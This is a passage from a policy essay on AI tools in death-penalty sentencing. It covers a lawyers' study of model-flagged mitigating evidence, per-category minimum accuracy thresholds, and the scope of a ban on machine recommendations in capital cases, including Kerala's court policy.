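The lawyers did not want to hand over the final decision. They preferred a tool that flagged too much to one that missed something, and complained that isolated passages lacked context. Newer models can read much longer texts, which might help. The three lawyers co-authored the study, and nobody measured whether the model improved an actual appeal. Still, the experiment illustrates a sensible division of work, because false alarms took the lawyers a few minutes to check and disagreements led them to reread the transcript.

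By the same figures, a lawyer who had read only the flagged passages would have missed at least half of what the assistants found, so relying on flags alone is risky.

A court could reduce that danger by testing the tool separately on each kind of evidence. In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose that developers release a language-model system only if it reaches a minimum score on every quality they measure, as well as on average. Suppose a tool finds 99% of references to age, 98% to remorse, 97% to duress and 96% to poverty, but only 60% of references to mental disability. Its average is 90%, but it would fail if the minimum for each kind were 85%. It should fail, because it misses Dupare's kind of evidence two times in five. *MERCI Cards* also treats disagreement among human reviewers as possible evidence of real differences between experts, which suits mitigating evidence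 better than forcing one answer.

### Excluding capital cases

A ban on machine recommendations in capital cases does not depend on anyone's vigilance. Without a recommendation, judges cannot anchor on it or take false reassurance from it, and the question of who is to blame for following bad advice does not arise. But a ban also gives up whatever a good model might contribute, including a recommendation of a life sentence that keeps an unsure judge from imposing death.

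The ban would have to start before the penalty hearing, because by then a prosecutor may already have used a model to choose which defendants should face death, or a police summary may have fixed the account of the crime. A rule that applied from the charging decision onwards, in every case in which the law allows death, would cover these earlier stages. It could still let the defence use a model to search the file.

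A ban would also have to cover every court that handles a capital case. Kerala's policy comes close to a ban at trial, but it applies only to the district courts, not to the High Court, which must confirm every death sentence.
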